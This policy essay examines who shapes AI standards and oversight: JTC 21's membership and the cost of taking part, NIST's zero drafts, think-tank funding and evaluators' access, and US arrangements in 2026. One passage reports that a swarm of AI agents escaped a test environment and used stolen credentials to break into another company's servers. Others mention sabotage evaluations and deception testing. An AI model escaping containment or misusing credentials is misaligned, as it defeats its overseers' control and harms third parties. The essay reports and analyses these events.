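CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others described as members, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143:

- 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made 78, or 55%.
- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%).
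- 13 came from civil society (9%).

The remaining 29 fit none of these groups. The second group mixes think tanks with universities, so the share of independent organisations could be from 9% to about 25%.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete, and it couldn't confirm every person's membership. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, companies and consultancies would make up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on who the 57 people missing from the list were. The count may also exaggerate consultants' share. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertised their membership, but consultants have a reason to advertise theirs, since a seat on JTC 21 may help them win clients.

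The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry makes up most of the experts. In January 2025, it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

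Both answers could be right if many consultants call themselves independent. Moving the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list out of the business column would cut the business share from 55% to 38%. Whether that would be fair depends on who pays them, which they don't have to declare. One expert with long experience described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions. This looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

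The balance in the national committees matters more, because they control the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had about 4% of the French places and two of the 89 British ones. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed, but can influence how that position develops and how firmly it is pressed.

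Membership lists also overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the subject closely and at most five wrote the standards. One well-prepared person from a charity can therefore have a lot of influence, if the charity can spare them for long enough.

### What one expert costs

Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that taking part in meetings while consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job. A full-time employee works about 1,650 hours a year. Average labour costs in Belgium, where many European campaign groups are based, were about €48 an hour in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. JTC 21 held plenary meetings in Dublin, Bath and Turin that year. The travel and fee figures below are assumptions, since some national bodies charge committee members and others, including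 Britain's, don't.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1,650 hours × €48 | €79,200 |
| Travel to plenary meetings | 3 trips × €1,200 | €3,600 |
| National membership fee | Assumed | €1,000 |
| **Total** | | **€83,800** |

An expert who spent half the year on JTC 21 would cost about €44,200. In the full-time estimate, staff time accounts for about 95% of the total, so free membership and cheaper travel would make little difference. A charity mainly needs funding for a salary for several years, because newcomers take time to become useful. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents.

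The EU pays some salaries. According to the European Commission, EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, and its average yearly grants for standards work are €1.65 million to SBS, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. But the grants cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from machinery to AI, and ETUC's would pay for only about four full-time experts across all of them. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees on JTC 21 alone, though they may not have worked on it full-time.

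In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Gornet (2025) drew on interviews with the committee's experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil-society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part, and were often frustrated.

Gornet also found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards quickly. Standards bodies kept their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, so the main standard on trustworthy AI risked largely repeating existing principles and laws. Even a well-funded rights group could spend years getting the word "fairness" into such a document without requiring any company to change anything.

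Gornet proposed writing standards for particular uses of AI instead. For example, a standard for hiring software could specify which groups of applicants to compare, which a trade union would know a lot about. But separate standards for hiring, credit, policing and schools could mean several times as many meetings for independent organisations, and each full-time expert costs around €84,000.

### What outsiders may see

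Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether a process with no public minutes or list of participants was democratic enough. The Commission replied in writing in January 2025 that members could read the minutes and the list, but that data protection and copyright prevented CEN and CENELEC from sharing them widely. It said that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part, and that the Commission was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it.

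Registering helps less than the Commission implied. The members' platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that expert. When participants use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal other people's identity or affiliation. So a charity that registered could learn who was arguing against it and still be unable to tell the public.

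In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission should apply rules to standards committees like those for its own expert groups, including public minutes and declarations of interests. The Commission replied that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This is a good argument against copying all the rules, but not against having consultants name their clients.

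The Commission had also told the Ombudsman that the public had no overriding right to see JTC 21's minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the EU's top court had never ruled on that question and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from CEN and CENELEC.

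Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the bodies to be more transparent. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow the suggestions, so the bodies, which have so far kept the minutes private, still decide whether to publish them.

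### Attempts to widen participation

SBS and ETUC persuaded JTC 21 to set up an inclusiveness task group in January 2023. Representatives of ETUC and ANEC now co-chair the group, which meets monthly. Its newsletter, which explains the committee's work to outsiders, had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. The group also ran the 2025 questionnaire on membership and proposed ways to make the process more inclusive. CEN and CENELEC keep the results and the proposals on the members' platform, so non-members can't read them.

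The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, March 2023) proposed larger changes: common specifications, a benchmarking institute, and more money and support for civil society. Common specifications remain only a fallback, and the Act calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks but does not create an institute. The EU has funded additional experts, but its regular operating grants still go to a small set of recognised organisations.

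The extra money for experts comes partly through StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that gives grants to individuals who work on standards. Other EU grants pay to recruit experts from civil society, universities and small companies. These grants can put people in influential positions. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of its fellows, from Germany, as convenor for EN 18286, the first standard completed for the AI Act. But a grant to an individual helps an independent organisation only if that person works for the organisation or shares its concerns, and StandICT.eu also supports experts who do neither.

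### Late standards and a shorter procedure

JTC 21 missed its 2025 deadline by a wide margin. A presentation published by the Council of the EU attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. By that account, wider participation contributed to the delay. A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, also delayed the work by more than a year. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies wanted Europe to adopt the standard for quality management, while others thought it didn't fit the Act.

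In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that they also allowed a standard to be published after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without the formal vote.

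The leaders of several standards projects objected and asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), which described the members of the new drafting groups as handpicked. The measures didn't exclude independent organisations as such, and ANEC was active, with experts in every working group. But a charity that could attend only occasionally was unlikely to qualify. Dropping the formal vote also removed such a charity's last chance to persuade national bodies to reject a text that had got worse since the enquiry.

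EN 18286, which sets out how a provider of high-risk AI should organise its quality management, was the first standard to be completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

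Independent organisations had an unusually large part in this standard. SBS led the working group that drafted it, and ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). JTC 21 also wrote a European text, although American companies had wanted it to adopt the international standard. But the Commission had ruled that the international standard was unsuitable, so the committee would probably have had to write its own anyway. The minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot trace a particular clause to ANEC. Because the standard covers how a company manages its work, the harder questions, such as how much bias is acceptable, are left to other standards or not addressed at all.

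The boards now have less reason to hurry. When they shortened the procedure, the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. If the remaining standards arrive close to their late-2026 target, companies will have about a year to apply them before the first duties take effect. CEN and CENELEC could also use some of that year to hold the formal votes they had planned to skip.

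### The American route: zero drafts

NIST takes public comments on its zero drafts before a standards committee starts work, whereas in Europe the public sees a standard only after the committee has written it. NIST began the project as a pilot in 2025, covering testing, documentation of models and data, terminology, and ways to reduce the risks of AI-made content.

NIST first publishes an outline and asks for comments. It then writes a fuller draft, seeks more comments and revises the draft before proposing it to a private standards body. In July 2025, for example, it released an outline for the standard on testing AI systems and took comments until September. Outsiders can comment without joining NIST's consortium.

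Sending comments to NIST is much cheaper than sitting on a committee. At the Belgian rate used above, a week spent writing them would cost a non-profit about €1,800. It also suits evaluators, who may know more about testing models than most people on a standards committee and only have to convince NIST's staff. The staff don't need consensus, so they can accept a suggestion that every large developer dislikes. They can also ignore it, and commenters have no vote to use against that decision.

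Once NIST hands over the draft, the private body can rewrite it, split it into several standards or drop it. If the draft goes to ISO, the main international standards body, each country has one vote. A standard normally needs the support of two-thirds of the countries taking part, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, so the United States can't protect NIST's wording alone. An independent organisation that wants to defend a paragraph must join the American committee that instructs the delegation, pay membership fees and put in the same long hours as in Europe.

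A zero draft keeps some influence after NIST hands it to a committee, because committees tend to keep much of the text they start from. That is why companies are keen to supply it. Corporate Europe Observatory found that seven of the international AI standards JTC 21 was considering had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies. A zero draft gives the committee a starting text from a public agency instead. NIST's staff can also join the committee and explain why a paragraph is there.

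NIST publishes its drafts, so outsiders can compare them with the finished standard. If a zero draft required developers to report failed tests and the final version only encouraged them to, an evaluator could point to the change but might not learn who had asked for it. JTC 21's working papers are confidential, so a European charity outside the committee can compare only the enquiry draft with the published standard.

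A zero draft could end up in European law. In 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones, and the European Commission has said it could accept international AI standards that fit the Act. The four Annex III organisations have no automatic right to attend the international committee that would handle such a draft, so a European consumer group that wants to influence it may find it easier to write to NIST.

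## Whether funders, access and careers bend what think tanks say

The experts whom independent organisations send to committees need funding, and some critics think the funders shape what the experts say. These critics regard think tanks as interested parties, like the companies on the same committees, but with less visible interests.

These critics disagree about whose interests think tanks serve. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) argued that industry, including the big technology companies, can capture European think tanks, and that their reports therefore favour soft regulation. Others blame a few rich philanthropists. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Critics complained that its money spread the view that AI's main danger is a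 future catastrophe. They feared that this would distract Congress from present harms such as discrimination and help the leading developers. For example, a licensing system for very powerful models would cost OpenAI relatively little but might keep a start-up out of the market.

Le Goff's evidence is thin. One of the two examples is a report on data centres and electricity that Le Goff co-wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Le Goff may therefore know from experience how such institutes work, but doesn't compare institutes that take company money with those that don't.

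### What experts say about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked experts how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops such models. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels and asked which ones mattered most. These came up most often:

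| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often privately or at dinners. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply computing power that universities can't afford. |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts about their systems and publicise flattering ones. |
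| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers. |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage and build relationships with journalists. |

The study's table has no separate row for think tanks. Three interviewees said that what happens in universities could also happen in think tanks, not that it does. Eight of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, who are well placed to know but have a reason to play it down. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, itself a think tank, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study.

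Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. This is weak evidence against the theory that warnings of catastrophe serve the big developers. But the study covered only corporate influence, so it doesn't show whether philanthropists have too much.

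Later researchers have looked at documents instead of opinions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles from around the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, and found 249 examples of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. However, news articles are poor evidence of quiet influence because they rarely report companies' grants to think tanks.

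Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies win by overloading officials with technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. Among comments of equal length, those from civil-society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as those from businesses. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information.

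Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, 13 of them civil-society groups. The researchers sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by who funded them. A think tank that depends on company donations would count as civil society, even if its well-referenced comment served a donor's interests.

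### Money

On 14 December 2023, soon after the US AI Safety Institute began, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to make through the institute. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they complained that NIST had not been open about the plan or announced a competition for the money. They also said that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy".

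The lawmakers didn't name the recipients. A later version of the article reported that two people familiar with the plan, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that RAND was one of the recipients. NIST's spokesperson confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to a *Wired* story that AIPressRoom reposted. On 19 December NIST asked the public for advice on testing AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

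In a footnote, the lawmakers had cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of research that failed peer review. RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented it. Open Philanthropy, a funder with strong views on the subject, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. This was a small share of RAND's income but probably a large share of its spending on AI safety.

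RAND's next publication on the subject, in January 2024, reported an experiment in which some teams planned biological attacks with the help of language models and others had only the internet. The two groups' plans were about equally workable. That result is little guide to today's models, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors were paying for alarming findings. The lawmakers had a better case against NIST, which should have been able to explain how it chose a partner, than against RAND's research.

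*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder also had ties to AI developers through a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic.

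The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called them a conflict of interest because fellows worked on policies that mattered to their funder. Horizon answered that the programme didn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. Even if that is true, a problem could remain, because people who already share a funder's worries are more likely to apply. Companies have used the same method. Wei and colleagues cite another 2023 Politico article, which reported that Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staff who worked on AI.

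Some organisations now publish enough for outsiders to judge how much they depend on their funders. METR lists its main donors, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In October 2024, less than a year after the House letter, METR and RAND won joint funding from a group of philanthropists (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

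METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. An earlier rule, which its founder, Barnes, described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, allowed gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. Even the stricter rule can't exclude every donor with a stake in AI. Jane Street, for example, bought shares in Anthropic in 2024.

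Other institutes depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Its donor list, *Funders*, shows three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, worth $26.1 million in total. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from the same funder. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. A gift that large may leave an institute freer than a modest yearly grant would, because the donor can't threaten to stop paying. The Center for Democracy and Technology takes money from large technology companies as well as foundations, so it relies less on any one donor but has more donors it could offend.

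Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that rival groups would expose a watchdog that had become too lenient, but rivals have less reason to do so when they rely on the same foundation for funding.

### Choosing allies or changing minds

None of these figures shows that a donor changed anyone's conclusions. Funders look for people who already agree with them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs, rather than paying them to change their view".

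This kind of funding can still distort a debate. Suppose ten institutes each publish ten reports a year on AI rules, and five want light rules while five want strict ones. If a company gives the five that want light rules enough money to double their output, 100 of the 150 reports will call for light rules, up from half. Nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest, but an official who reads all the reports may conclude that expert opinion has shifted. A foundation that funds only people worried about catastrophe can produce the same effect in the other direction.

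Evidence that a funder changed what an institute said is much rarer. The best-known case in technology policy is from 2017, when the Washington think tank New America parted with its Open Markets team. The team's head, Barry Lynn, had just praised an EU fine against Google. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million. New America blamed Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues and denied that Google was responsible. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that Google asked for anything.

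Epoch AI is a clearer but smaller case of a funder restricting what a research organisation could disclose. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch released in November 2024. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch later said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder.

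OpenAI had paid for the test, but this did not stop Epoch from later publishing an unfavourable result. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. Part of the gap probably came from differences in the model and the computing power behind it, but the result was still embarrassing for OpenAI.

Medical researchers have measured this problem more systematically. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that studies with company sponsors reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Drug trials have clear results, which makes such a comparison possible. To do the same for think tanks, researchers would have to record what each institute recommended before and after a large grant, and compare that with what similar institutes without such a grant recommended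 over the same period. Without that comparison, they could easily mistake a general change in opinion about AI for the influence of money.

### Access

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model. The company decides when testing starts, how long it lasts, which employees may answer questions and whether the evaluator gets a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get less time with the next model, or a worse version of it.

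Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited its free access to models as an example. Several developers let METR use their models for general research as well as for particular evaluations. METR still accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies charge for using a model), but doesn't say how much they are worth. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for the tokens or do less research.

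Developers also expect secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover developers' models and METR's own relationships with developers, policy work and funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. These precautions are sensible, because a leak could reveal trade secrets and no developer would share a model with a careless evaluator. But they mean that outsiders may never learn that a test took place, or that METR found something it couldn't publish.

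METR has been fairly modest about what it can do under these conditions. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, its reviewers had to assume that the company was answering many of their questions in good faith. METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it, unlike an accountant auditing a listed company, who has a legal right to see the books.

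A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 also raised a worry about the employees who talk to evaluators. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that three employees had left OpenAI after an internal investigation. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and he had received no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed that OpenAI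 had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It didn't say publicly what they had shared.

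Without that information, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for giving an evaluator material that the company never agreed to share, and people who lose their jobs have a reason to prefer a more flattering explanation. Korbak's account concerns only his own dismissal. METR had published its report a month earlier, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed a finding.

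The dismissals could still make METR's next investigation harder. An engineer who would once have answered a question immediately might now ask a lawyer first, or give the shortest true answer. METR would then learn less, even with the same contract and the same models. Members of NIST's consortium know that they need clearance before publishing some articles. A developer's employees may have no such clear rule about what they can tell an evaluator, so cautious ones probably say less than they are allowed to.

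### Careers

AI policy is a small field, so people often move between companies, governments, foundations and independent organisations. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that worked on making models do what people intend, then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute appointed him head of AI safety.

The appointment made sense because few people knew more about testing models for dangerous abilities and the institute had little money to train anyone. But it gave a former OpenAI employee a senior post at a body that would test OpenAI's models and work with evaluators such as METR. According to a March 2024 report by the technology site VentureBeat, some NIST staff, whom it did not name, threatened to resign over Christiano's links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety funding.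 Christiano removed one obvious conflict of interest when he joined by giving up his place on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

Elham Tabassi moved the other way. After leading the work on NIST's AI risk framework, Tabassi joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings gained someone who knows how official guidance is made, which most think tanks badly need. Because NIST published the framework in January 2023, well before Tabassi left, this case gives little reason for the usual worry that officials who hope for a job at an institute will avoid upsetting its donors.

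Experts disagree about how much these moves matter. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, both at American think tanks, did not yet consider them a major issue in AI policy. An executive at an advocacy group was more worried and compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry. A policy analyst pointed out that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as companies. People who spend years together at such events may come to share assumptions even if nobody offers them a job or a grant.

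Shared backgrounds don't always make people compliant, though. Balesni worked at Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Korbak came from Britain's AI Security Institute, so two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked for outside testers. Tom Cunningham, an economist now on METR's staff, left OpenAI in 2025 after reportedly complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. METR has also hired Ajeya Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy, so its staff include people from both AI companies and funders, the two groups that critics suspect of steering think tanks.

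Former employees can bring obligations as well as opinions. Barnes signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when leaving the company, which would be an awkward promise for someone who runs an evaluator. Barnes assumed that the agreement couldn't forbid true and reasonable criticism, and later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. Barnes also held OpenAI shares, and sold them all to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Selling shares removes a direct financial interest in a company's success, but not the influence of friendships or the hope of a future job, which are much harder to disclose.

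### Questions to ask about an institute

Annual reports, grant databases and staff biographies will answer some of these questions. An institute should be willing to answer the rest.

- How much of its income comes from its largest funder, and could it pay its staff for a year without that money?
- Does it disclose free computing and access to models as well as cash?
- What did it recommend before its largest grant? If its position was the same, the funder probably chose an ally. If the position changed soon afterwards, the institute should be able to point to new evidence.
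- Has it published anything that a major funder, or a company whose models it uses, would have preferred to keep quiet?
- Can a company delay, edit or block its reports, and do the reports say so?
- Do its senior staff own shares in AI companies or have agreements that limit what they can say about a former employer?

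## Designs meant to keep such bodies independent

An institute can name its donors and turn down company money, but only someone with power over developers can give it the right to test an unreleased model or read what a developer tells the government. In 2026 the US government made three new arrangements for overseeing advanced AI, and independent organisations had almost no part in them. Meanwhile, people outside the government proposed bodies that would give such organisations more to do, or better protect them from the companies they check.

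### What the US government set up in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an order giving officials 60 days to write a procedure for reviewing new AI models. Under the order, a developer may give the government a model up to 30 days before release but doesn't need a licence to release it. In early summer the government still handled new models case by case. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, and the White House then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

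On 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework at the White House with leading companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The companies agreed to the framework, and the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from leaks and from documents that Protect Democracy obtained by suing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national-security risk. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined either term. Openly available models appear to be excluded. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, and the government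 may classify the tests behind that decision.

Neither report mentions an independent organisation at the meeting. On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They included Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. The groups accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance also signed, so NIST's limits on what consortium members may say evidently didn't stop them.

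On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
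3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. No independent organisation signed it. An evaluator such as METR could serve as the outside auditor, but so could a commercial firm.

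A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026). They report to the president and the chief of staff. The vice-president and the Treasury secretary will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). By mid-October the Force had started work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

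In his announcement, Trump lists public-interest groups among those the Force will "engage", along with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Companies have been offered something more substantial. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, though it is unclear whether they will. Clayton has experience of supervising such a body because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020.

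### The administration's case and its critics

The administration wants to move quickly without a new regulator. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the June order aims to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation and protect computer systems from attack, while working with companies. Clayton said American leadership in AI mattered more than anything else for national security. A voluntary review also gives developers more warning than an overnight export ban did.

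The accord is a concession by the companies, at least on paper. Developers had spent months in Brussels resisting compulsory outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign the EU code. In Washington, Meta and five other companies promised an outside check. They may have found this promise easier to make because nobody can fine them for breaking it.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission now at Brookings, argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026). Google and Meta both signed the accord and donate to Brookings, so this is a small example of a think tank publishing something its funders probably disliked.

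Auditors made a similar complaint. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, described a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Another auditor warned in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless firms could undercut careful ones. Both sell audits and would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but they have a point. If nobody defines an adequate audit, a developer can hire the least thorough firm and still keep its promise.

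Several critics objected to the secrecy of the August framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually opposes AI regulation, saw the framework as a disguised licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wanted oversight placed in a civilian agency, as a bill she co-sponsors would do. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compared the June order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can examine later. National security is a good reason to hide the questions in a test for bioweapons knowledge, but a poor reason to hide which models the government tests and what happens if one fails.

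### An industry-funded body on the FINRA model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known design, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body that would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier-class". Developers would share such models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. With help from federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

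Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the watchdog's board to have a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Industry would provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive staff and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan (Claims Journal, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar proposal.

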